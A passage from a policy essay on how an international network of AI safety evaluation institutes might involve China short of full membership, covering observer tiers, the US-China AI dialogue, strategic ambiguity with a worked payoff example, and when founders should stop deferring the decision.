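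The older bodies also had time. IIASA's founders took six years, from 1966 to 1972, to go from an idea to a charter, and the seismologists worked for eighteen years before governments began to negotiate the treaty. Their instruments improved, but an underground explosion in 1994 was much like one in 1976. If AI evaluators postponed a difficult question for fifteen years, as the seismologists did with telling explosions from earthquakes, the models it concerned would have been out of use for more than a decade.

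## Forms of participation short of full membership

Founders who can't agree to admit a rival as a full member can offer it a more limited form of participation, as CERN did when it made Russia an observer. An evaluation network has about six such options: the rival can read published results, send scientists as individuals, become an observer or an associate member, join particular working groups, or deal separately with one of the members. These are listed roughly from least to most involvement, though a working group may involve more shared work than associate membership but carry less status.

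### How China came to be outside

China took part in the summits that led to the Network. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite fierce opposition to China's presence. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised support for "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments for companies. But China did not sign the governments' statement that started the Network, and it was not a member at the San Francisco launch in November 2024. Individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings there.

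It is still unclear why China was absent from the network. DigiChina reports three guesses that observers made in private: China had been slow to set up an institute, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared founding an institute and then not getting an invitation. A lesser status might have suited both sides if the organisers were reluctant to admit China as a full member, but offering one could have made matters worse if Beijing feared embarrassment, since the seat would have been visibly inferior.

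### Published results

A state that only reads the Network's publications can still learn a lot, since the Network has put its joint test reports and best-practice guidance online. This adds no risk for members, who can also read a rival state's published work, some of which is useful. Adan and colleagues point to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

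Ideas can also spread without full membership. After the Seoul commitments, a Chinese industry consortium guided by the industry ministry wrote a domestic version, and seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. The study suggests that safety practices may last longer when a country adopts them through its own institutions than when a rigid international framework prescribes them. This is better evidence about promises than about tests, because a company can copy a promise from a document, while the three institutes in the Network's pilot had to exchange code and logs before their scores agreed.

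The weakness of this option is that neither side has to communicate with the other. If a Chinese team reran a published test and got a different score, it would not have to tell the members, and they would not have to reply if it did. The network could partly fix this by naming a contact for corrections and publishing its answers to outside teams.

### Individual scientists

A network can invite named experts without deciding whether to admit their government. Adan and colleagues suggested four Chinese scholars who had co-written a paper on extreme AI risks with Western researchers: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who have technical backgrounds, and Xue Lan and Qiqi Gao, who work on policy. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing about AI.

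The members would gain advice from people who know the Chinese laboratories. China would learn which dangers foreign institutes take seriously, and its experts might gain influence at home. Singer and colleagues trace China's institute partly to scholars who had taken part in similar international discussions.

An invited scientist, however, can't give foreign testers access to a company's model or make commitments on the government's behalf. A Chinese academic's attendance also isn't entirely private, because the state supervises research institutions and university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Members should assume that Beijing will learn what they say. This hardly matters when they are discussing scoring rules, but it rules out sharing working jailbreaks.

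#### A joint paper on verification

Researchers can sometimes begin preparatory work before their governments do. On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking whether the two countries keep AI safety commitments. It draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how to turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. A promise to test dangerous models before release, for example, means little until the parties name the test, the version of the model and the date.

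The paper discusses three approaches to verification that could work together. Oversight-based verification relies on people who examine what a developer does, proof-based verification on technical proof that a claim is true, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips and data centres that run the models. An earlier Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), outlines an infrastructure-based scheme. The parties would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up another data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run computations without exposing private data.

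A centre of that kind might also run secret tests on closed models without exposing the test items or the models' parameters, but someone would have to build it and both governments would have to trust it. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms they discuss are at different stages of maturity, and their paper is for now mostly a research agenda. Finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

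### Observers and associate members

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy just before the San Francisco meeting, proposed three tiers of membership.

| Tier | Who belongs | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the network |
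| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is new, or that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups, use some shared resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share information |
| Observer | International organisations, universities, companies and governments with no active safety work | Join particular working groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice |

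Under one proposal, China's government could become an associate, or particular Chinese institutions and individuals could become observers. Britain did something similar at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

As an observer, a Chinese laboratory would hear technical discussions and could work on a project that interested it. The network would get the laboratory's expertise without giving Beijing a formal place. But observers have few obligations, so a laboratory could attend for years, report home and contribute nothing. Adan and colleagues also warn that too many observers could make the network unwieldy.

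They would also let AI companies in as observers, perhaps on condition that the companies honour voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the commitments there, and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris in February 2025. A Chinese company might therefore meet part of the condition before its government had any status in the network.

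Associate membership is the lowest form of participation that would give China's government a recognised place. As an associate, China would have duties, and members could ask it for a test result or a missing log. But it would share a tier with countries that had barely started, although its developers are closer to the frontier than those of most core members. Beijing might refuse for that reason, or it might accept because it expected full membership to follow, while the core members regarded the arrangement as permanent. Founders could avoid that misunderstanding by publishing what an associate must do to move up, or by stating that they don't promise full membership.

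The design also gives every core member access to everything the network shares, which would discourage members from sharing sensitive tests. Tiers are a sensible way to decide who votes and attends, but not who receives sensitive tests such as hacking tasks.

#### The CSIS recommendations

CSIS proposed a simpler arrangement in 2024. More countries could join, but only after showing they had enough expertise and capacity to contribute. Countries that did not qualify could work with the network through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the G20. In the long run, members that contributed more money, staff and expertise would have a greater say.

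This scheme mainly addresses the worry that weaker members will slow the network down. But a Chinese testing office would probably pass the entry test more easily than some of the founders, since Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. If influence followed contributions, China could also become one of the most powerful members. CSIS wanted the United States to lead the network, so it presumably didn't intend this. Founders who object to China for political reasons would need a rule that excludes it on those grounds, because a test of competence won't keep China out.

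### Who would take a Chinese seat

The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which held its launch event in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes and said it had government support. It is a coalition of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

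In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, had been founded with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The researchers concluded that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it was not set up to test models itself. This suited Beijing, which could join the discussions without choosing among competing institutions or imposing tests that might hold back Chinese developers.

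A coalition can still be a full member, since Canada and France also assembled their institutes from existing organisations and both belong to the Network. It is less clear whether the association fits the Network's description of its members as technical organisations with a government mandate, because its relationship with the Chinese government is ambiguous and its member bodies do the testing. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy have all evaluated models for risks ranging from output that damages China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

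CAICT comes closest to the description, because it tests models and belongs to the industry ministry. In July 2026 it also invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluations. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is another possibility. It appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models, but DigiChina notes that it was not on the association's list of members.

Some of the other members would cause problems. The Beijing academy is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, does some work for the military industry. If the network sent a document to the association, all eight bodies might see it.

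An invitation to China should therefore name the office that will do the testing. The association could speak for China at general meetings, while CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory ran the tests and received the documents needed for them. If Beijing insisted on sending the association to everything, that would suggest it wanted to be represented more than it wanted to test models, and the members could adjust their offer.

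### Working groups

Adan and colleagues distinguish standing groups, which continue indefinitely, from project groups, which have one task and an end date. They think project groups especially suit Chinese research institutions, because a bad experience would last only as long as the project and would help members decide whom to invite next time.

A group could have nine months to validate a Mandarin test of how well models protect private data, using public test items and a Chinese model that anyone can download. Teams in Shanghai, Singapore and Paris would write a protocol, run the test separately, exchange their logs and publish the results. The Shanghai team would gain practice and credit. The other two would see whether the Chinese testers reported a poor result for a Chinese model as frankly as any other, which would be much harder to judge from a general meeting.

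According to Singer and colleagues, Singapore, a member of the Network, has worked with the Beijing academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

If a project group is so cautious that it handles only harmless material, its success shows little about whether the partner would protect a secret. Information can leak between groups, because the same British engineer might test privacy with a Chinese team and work on cyberattacks with an American one. The Entity List might also keep American testers from working with some Chinese partners. A group could go ahead without the Americans, but it would then lack the government that has the most agreements with leading developers.

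### A separate channel between Washington and Beijing

A member can talk to the rival directly instead of waiting for the Network. During Biden's presidency, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. An article in Lawfare welcomed the dialogue but warned that diplomats would have to work quickly to keep up with the research. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the talks among the summit's most important results but considers them vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification.

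On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue at that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

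The United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI and an incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The two governments' texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

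The plans came closer to the Network's own work in November. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also intend to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing such models. If they do, the American government will be discussing evaluation methods with China, which is not a member of the Network.

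Much of this is still a plan. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety. On 20 November Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held the round due that month.

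#### What the channel can and can't replace

China gets more from its AI talks with the United States than it would as an associate of the Network, because it deals as an equal with the government whose companies lead the field. The United States gets information. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think Washington can learn from the talks about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The Network's other members get only what the Americans choose to pass on. Britain, as coordinator, could ask the American institute to share with the Network any testing methods the two sides exchange.

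A two-party channel suits emergencies because it can carry a warning quickly, without going through a committee. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on crisis management and shared weaknesses in cybersecurity, despite their mistrust. The channel is less suitable for validating tests because there is no third team to help show which one made the mistake when two teams get different scores.

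The talks also depend on the rest of the relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains after Shenzhen. A quarrel over chips could end the talks even if chips are left off the agenda, particularly since the first session took place within trade negotiations. A technical project in the Network, with its own staff and timetable, might be easier to protect from such disputes.

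### Signs that a partial arrangement is failing

The first sign of a problem is often who attends. Diplomats belong at a meeting about rules, but if a partner sends only diplomats to a meeting about test logs, nobody in its delegation can explain a score. Members should watch for this especially with the Chinese association, since its main job is to represent China. They can ask each partner to name an engineer for every project and treat the engineer's repeated absence as a reason to end the project.

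Working groups can also keep meeting after they stop producing tests. They may publish principles or plan further meetings, which look like progress from outside. A simple check is whether the group has released a protocol, code or scores since its last review. Members should apply the same check to themselves. The Network published no joint exercise for more than a year after July 2025, so a quiet group with a Chinese partner might be no slower than the rest of the Network.

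A one-sided exchange can be hard to notice. A partner may ask for detailed methods but offer only finished reports, or share results only when its own country's models did well. The members can test for this by asking for the complete logs of a run that both sides already know failed. A single refusal may be due to a company protecting its secrets or a slow ministry, but a partner that always refuses is not really taking part.

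Sometimes the members are at fault. If they move every serious discussion to a private meeting, the observers will see only formalities, and the partner's best engineers will soon spend their time elsewhere. Members should then either give the partner real work or admit that they only want it to read the published results.

An incident channel needs a different check, because it may go unused for months. The two governments could send a practice alert and time the reply. If nobody answers, or officials take several days to decide who should reply, the channel would probably fail in an emergency too.

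Members are often reluctant to end an arrangement that has become useless, because ending it looks like a diplomatic insult. Fixed terms like CERN's would make it easier to end, especially if renewal after a year or two required both sides to show something they had produced together.

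## Leaving the membership question open at the founding

Founders who can't agree on offering a rival an observer's seat or a place in a working group can still start the network. They can write a founding document that neither admits nor excludes the rival, begin testing among themselves, and return to the question when they know more. This is strategic ambiguity, a deliberate choice to postpone the decision.

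Suppose a testing office in Beijing writes to ask to join. If the network has failed to decide on membership, nobody has the authority to answer, so the letter goes unanswered. If the network has published a path to entry, the secretariat sends a list of conditions, and an office that meets them gets a seat. If the network has chosen strategic ambiguity, it replies without saying yes or no, explaining what it does, what kind of office takes part, and that members consider each request as it comes. The members have already agreed privately on who will decide and roughly when.

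The phrase also commonly describes the American practice of not saying whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) applies it to swing states in the politics of AI. A network's founders would find it harder to stay vague about their plans than a single government would, because any one of them could end the ambiguity by speaking plainly.

### A case borrowed from diplomacy

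The leading proposals for evaluation networks do not recommend strategic ambiguity. Zelikow and colleagues relied on "clear articulation" of their small defence circle, so everyone would know which circle China was in. Adan and colleagues also preferred explicit tiers.

The Hoover essay contains one argument for waiting. Zelikow and colleagues call it "premature and unwise" to copy the nuclear world's formal division between "haves" and "have nots", because the supposed haves had not yet worked out their own principles and institutions. They also describe China as "not yet part of the network of AISIs", which leaves room for it to join later. The Network's members have learned a good deal since 2024 but have not yet settled what to share with one another, so the argument still partly holds.

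Diplomats have long used deliberate vagueness, which they call constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China, without saying whether it agreed. The United States and China could then build a relationship despite their disagreement about Taiwan, which continues today.

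Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement of 1998 is closer to a membership dispute. The parties promised to use their influence to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. The text did not say plainly whether Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), could enter government before the IRA gave up its weapons. Each side could sign because each read the text differently, but the parties resumed the argument as soon as they had to form a government. Ministers took office only in December 1999, Britain suspended the new government about ten weeks later, and the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. The ambiguity made a valuable agreement possible but also led to years of disputes.

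### Why founders might stay silent

The most practical reason to leave the question open is that founders who disagree about admitting China can still agree on tests. Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission all backed the September call for UN members to consider a universal institution on AI, while the United States has voted against even a UN panel of experts. If these governments had to agree on a rule about China first, they might never run a joint test. A founding document that didn't address China's membership would let them begin testing.

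Technical work builds trust, which is another argument for ambiguity, but it does so mainly among the people who do the work. When the American, British and Singaporean teams traced their different mathematics scores to a few settings, they learned how far they could rely on one another. A Chinese office that read about it afterwards learned much less, and the three teams learned nothing about that office. If the founders leave the membership question open, they therefore need to include the rival in some shared task, such as a project group on harmless material. Otherwise, after two years, they will trust each other more but know the rival no better.

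A rival that might still be admitted has a reason to behave well. A Chinese office hoping for an invitation might publish a poor result for a Chinese model, or warn foreign institutes about a fault it had found. This incentive works only if the office wants to join and knows which conduct would improve its chances. Some Chinese scholars say that China stays away from the Network partly by choice.

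Founders can keep most of this incentive by announcing what conduct they will consider, without promising a seat to every office that meets their criteria. For example, they could say that they look at whether an office reports bad scores for its own country's models. But if a state meets every stated criterion and the members still refuse it, other candidates will conclude that the criteria were a pretence. Founders who have already decided never to admit a particular state should therefore not use this method.

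### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows when waiting pays. Suppose a bloc-anchored network is worth 6 units to its founders. An open network is worth 10 if the rival cooperates and −2 if it does not, and the founders put the chance of cooperation at 0.4. Opening now is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8,

so the founders would do better with the bloc. But suppose they can wait, find out which kind of rival they face, and then choose. If waiting costs 1 unit, it is worth

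0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 6.6.

Waiting is slightly better than the bloc because the founders get the 10 when the rival is cooperative and avoid the −2 when it is not. Waiting would be worth 7.6 if the delay did no harm, so the bloc becomes better once that harm exceeds 1.6.

| Situation | Open now | Bloc | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.8 | 6 | 6.6 | Wait |
| Waiting costs 2 | 2.8 | 6 | 5.6 | Bloc |
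| Chance of cooperation is 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 | 5.8 | Bloc |
| Chance of cooperation is 0.5 | 4.0 | 6 | 7.0 | Wait |
| Chance of cooperation is 0.9 | 8.8 | 6 | 8.6 | Open now |
| The founders' evidence is right 80% of the time | 2.8 | 6 | 5.3 | Bloc |

If waiting reduces the founders' payoff by 1, waiting is best when the chance that a rival will cooperate is between 25% and 87.5%. Founders who are nearly sure whether the rival will cooperate gain nothing by putting off the decision.

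The last row is the most worrying for supporters of ambiguity. The starting case assumes that the founders learn which kind of rival they face, but a rival that wants the test items has a strong reason to act cooperatively until it gets them. If the founders' evidence is right 80% of the time for either kind of rival, they admit a cooperative rival in 32% of cases, admit a hostile one by mistake in 12%, and keep the bloc in the other 56%. The result is 6.32 before the deduction for waiting and 5.32 after it, which is worse than choosing the bloc at once. With that deduction, waiting would be better only if their evidence were right more than about 91% of the time.

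So founders should wait only if they have a way to learn more about the rival. They would learn very little from years of polite speeches, and more from a joint test in which the rival had to report an embarrassing score or from a period of real access to one of its closed models.

The example also undervalues the bloc by treating it as permanent. The Financial Action Task Force began as a bloc and later admitted rivals. Suppose the founders announce a closed network, learn as much about the rival as they would under ambiguity, and can reverse the decision later at a loss of 2 units. They lose those units only in the 40% of cases where they want to open, so this plan is worth 7.6 − 0.8 = 6.8, a little more than ambiguity. Ambiguity does better only if a reversal would lose more than 2.5 units, which might happen if a public refusal insulted the rival badly or if legislators wrote the exclusion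 into law. Otherwise the case for staying silent depends on two factors the example leaves out: the disagreement among the founders and the rival's incentive to behave well.

### How to write a text that leaves the question open

The simplest way to leave membership open is to name the network's purpose instead of its members. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the signatories, including China, supported "an internationally inclusive network" of safety research without committing to a list of countries. The Network's mission statement similarly describes members as technical organisations with a government mandate. By contrast, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, implicitly excluded China. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, it defined itself around human rights and its members'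 shared democratic values.

Neutral wording has limited effect, because outsiders also judge the Network by its members. The same study classes it as "values-gated", although the Network's mission statement doesn't refer to values. The membership, ten friendly governments with no newcomers in two years, evidently influenced that label more than the text did. There is also no public evidence that the founders chose their wording to leave room for China, and they may simply have been describing themselves.

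Technical entry criteria leave more discretion over membership than they seem to, because AI safety institutes differ so much. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that the EU's AI Office, unlike any other institute, has regulatory powers and does almost no research, yet it represents the EU at the institutes' meetings. A criterion loose enough to cover the present members would probably cover a Chinese office too. A stricter one, such as a record of completed joint tests, would let founders defend either admitting or excluding that office.

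The verb in the admission clause matters too, because "the network shall admit any office that meets these criteria" gives outside offices a published path to entry, while "members may invite an office that meets these criteria" leaves the decision with the members. Founders can also list the first participants in an annex, which they can change without reopening the main text.

A participant whose status is a problem can sign a separate document. When ten new partners joined Pax Silica in June 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, Taiwan endorsed the group's principles through a separate joint statement. This let the other governments avoid treating Taiwan as another signatory state. A Chinese office could similarly exchange letters with the Network about reporting standards while its membership remained undecided.

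Founders should be much clearer about who will eventually decide. Adan and colleagues suggested a small steering body with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for other core members. If that body had to agree unanimously on new members, the United States could keep China out for good, even if the public text left the question open. A two-thirds vote of the members on a fixed date would keep both answers possible.

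A workable founding clause might read: "The network brings together government-mandated offices that test advanced AI models. Its members may invite further offices that have completed a joint test with at least two members, and will review participation after 24 months." Governments that disagree about admitting China can all sign this, knowing that they will have to debate the question at the 24-month review.

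### OpenAI's changing wording

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body for AI with China as a member. He said it could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and could be built by connecting the American institute, CAISI, with AI safety institutes elsewhere. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

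| Date | Occasion | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Lehane's briefing in Washington | Countries around the world, "including China, potentially" |
| 2 June | OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law | "Democratic nations" |
| 17 June | Lehane's remarks after the G7 lunch in Évian | "the different democratic countries" |
| 1 July | Altman's article in the *Financial Times* | "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" |
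| 15 July | Lehane's essay for OpenAI | Altman's formula, within an approach "built on democratic values" |

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that the institutes' network develop shared methods and "confidence-building measures" so that governments can judge whether others are keeping agreed safeguards. Diplomats normally use that term for arrangements between adversaries, so it is a slightly odd choice in a plan for democracies. The blueprint also asks for tighter export controls to protect America's lead in computing power.

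Altman's article of 1 July has the most open wording since May. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to those who took part and followed the rules. This condition concerns conduct and does not mention a country's form of government, so on its face China could qualify.

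The remaining terms make Chinese participation less likely. The forum would be "US-led", so China would have to follow rules written under its rival's leadership. The reward would be access to technology, but OpenAI had asked a month earlier for stronger controls on the hardware China most wants. The formula also does not specify who decides whether a country has followed the rules. If the American government decides, the forum is close to a bloc, even though the invitation to join is open.

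Although the forum was mostly described in terms of democracies, it was mostly compared to institutions with broader membership. Altman cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards. At Évian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 leaders created after the financial crisis and which he once chaired, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). China belongs to the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board and takes part in global aviation rules.

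It is not clear that OpenAI planned this. The May remarks were for reporters on the eve of a summit with China, and the blueprint was for American lawmakers. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, also wrote largely about American legislation and quoted Altman's sentence to support a democratic framework. A company can use different words for different audiences because it doesn't have to invite members, but a government that put Altman's sentence into a founding document would have to decide before the first meeting whether to invite China.

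### The American draft letter

A powerful government can end the ambiguity by demanding that countries choose. On 14 August 2026, Reuters described a draft State Department letter that would tell 35 countries, all of which had signed the AI Opportunity statement in June, to stay out of competing initiatives. An American official explained the letter's purpose as "you can't have it both ways." According to the version of the report in The Jerusalem Post, the draft describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as "a commitment", which a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

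The draft letter does not name China or WAICO. Founders who want to keep membership open use the same technique, but here it serves to restrict membership. The threat also goes further than the agreements behind it. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Pax Silica*, the framework is non-binding, and the letter is an attempt to make it binding. Some of the addressees have not joined Pax Silica and have signed only the looser statement, which expresses a "common purpose" with the United States.

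The State Department does not appear to have sent the letter. It had not publicly adopted the draft's position by 21 August, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). On 9 November, Alekeyev wrote in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) that the letter was still unsent and its wording could change.

#### Kazakhstan in both camps

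Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Reuters reported that this had alarmed Washington. Its AI minister signed the American Pax Silica declaration in June, three weeks before WAICO's founding ceremony in Shanghai. At a conference in Shanghai the day after the ceremony, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

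Kazakhstan has practical reasons to deal with both the United States and China. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. The country also plans a $10 billion data centre site with 100,000 more processors. But it built one of its national language models, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan manages the tension by offering Washington support for American norms and a place to promote them, and offering Beijing its presence in a Chinese institution.

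Each side has some leverage. Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before it could open its first supercomputer, so Washington could hurt it without sending any letter. But Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, and American officials may well hesitate to push such a supplier towards China. By early November Kazakhstan had said nothing publicly about the draft and was still working with both governments.

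Its experience suggests that a leaked threat is not enough to make a useful partner choose, though a smaller state with no uranium might have given way in August.

The letter could still matter to the Network, because most of its members have signed the Pax Silica declaration. If Washington sent it, they would want to know whether a joint test with a Chinese office counted as a "duplicative initiative", a phrase that could be read either way. They could also reasonably ask why they should avoid talking to Beijing when Washington has its own AI dialogue with Beijing and intends to exchange evaluation practices there.

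### Early rules and rival bodies

Critics of leaving the question open object that the founders will write the rules before the rival joins. Some of the founders' choices will look technical but reflect their own priorities. Chinese institutions, for example, have tested models for output that damages China's image, which the Network's members are unlikely to count as a safety failure. A Chinese office that joined in 2028 would have to persuade ten governments to change a list of harms that was already written. Supporters of a bloc may consider this an advantage, and it is also an advantage in the theory of starting small, for much the same reason.

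Most early rules in evaluation, though, do not last long. The Network's guidance of July 2026 does not cover AI agents, which the members will take up next, so a newcomer could still help write much of the important text. Seats and votes last much longer than methods. Permanent places on a steering body would keep Britain and the United States in charge however the models changed. Founders who want to keep the membership question open should therefore avoid permanent places, and could let the founding rules lapse after three years unless all the members at that time readopt them.

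The other common objection is that the rival will use the time to build its own body. WAICO grew from 29 members to 38 in the month after its founding. China was also gaining influence without any organisation. The Next Web reports more than three billion downloads of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in six months. In the example above, if the rival's own network lowered the chance of cooperation from 0.4 to 0.2, waiting would be worth less than the bloc.

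But an early invitation to a testing network might not have prevented any of this, since WAICO has a different purpose. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes also followed years of positioning by Chinese policy figures, according to a Carnegie Endowment study, which traces the underlying interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. An open refusal would probably have encouraged a rival body at least as much as silence did.

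The Chinese academy's invitation to pool evaluations is the rival project that matters most here, because it would do the Network's own job. An office that has spent three years building tests with other partners will have its own protocols and less need of anyone else's. The objection is therefore weak if the membership question stays open for a year or two, but strong if there is no deadline for settling it.

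### When to stop waiting

Because members will always find reasons to put off an awkward decision, they should agree at the founding on events that would force one. Five seem especially telling:

- **A qualified office applies.** If it has finished a joint test and asks in writing to join, further silence amounts to a refusal, and the office will treat it as one.
- **The dispute begins to hold up the work.** For example, two members may refuse to send a protocol to the others until they know who will eventually receive it.
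- **The rival's best models become unavailable abroad.** China's proposed export controls could have this effect. Members would then lose test results for every month they waited.
- **A competing network publishes a joint test.** From then on, other governments have a real alternative, and each exercise makes the two sets of methods harder to reconcile.
- **The members have stopped learning.** If a year has passed with no shared project and no new evidence about the rival's conduct, they are paying for the delay and getting nothing for it.

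A clear American position would also settle much of the question. If the United States said it would leave a network that admitted China, the other members would have to choose between the two countries, and vague wording would no longer help them. If the American-Chinese dialogue led to a real exchange of testing methods, the members could ask for the same terms.

Members could decide who may join separately for each kind of work. They could publish how others can join work on reporting standards and public benchmarks, while sharing secret test items only among the founders. They should also agree in advance on what happens if they still disagree at the review date. Without such a rule, the government that most wants delay gets it by doing nothing. A sensible default would be to open the low-risk work to any competent office and keep the sensitive work closed until the next review.
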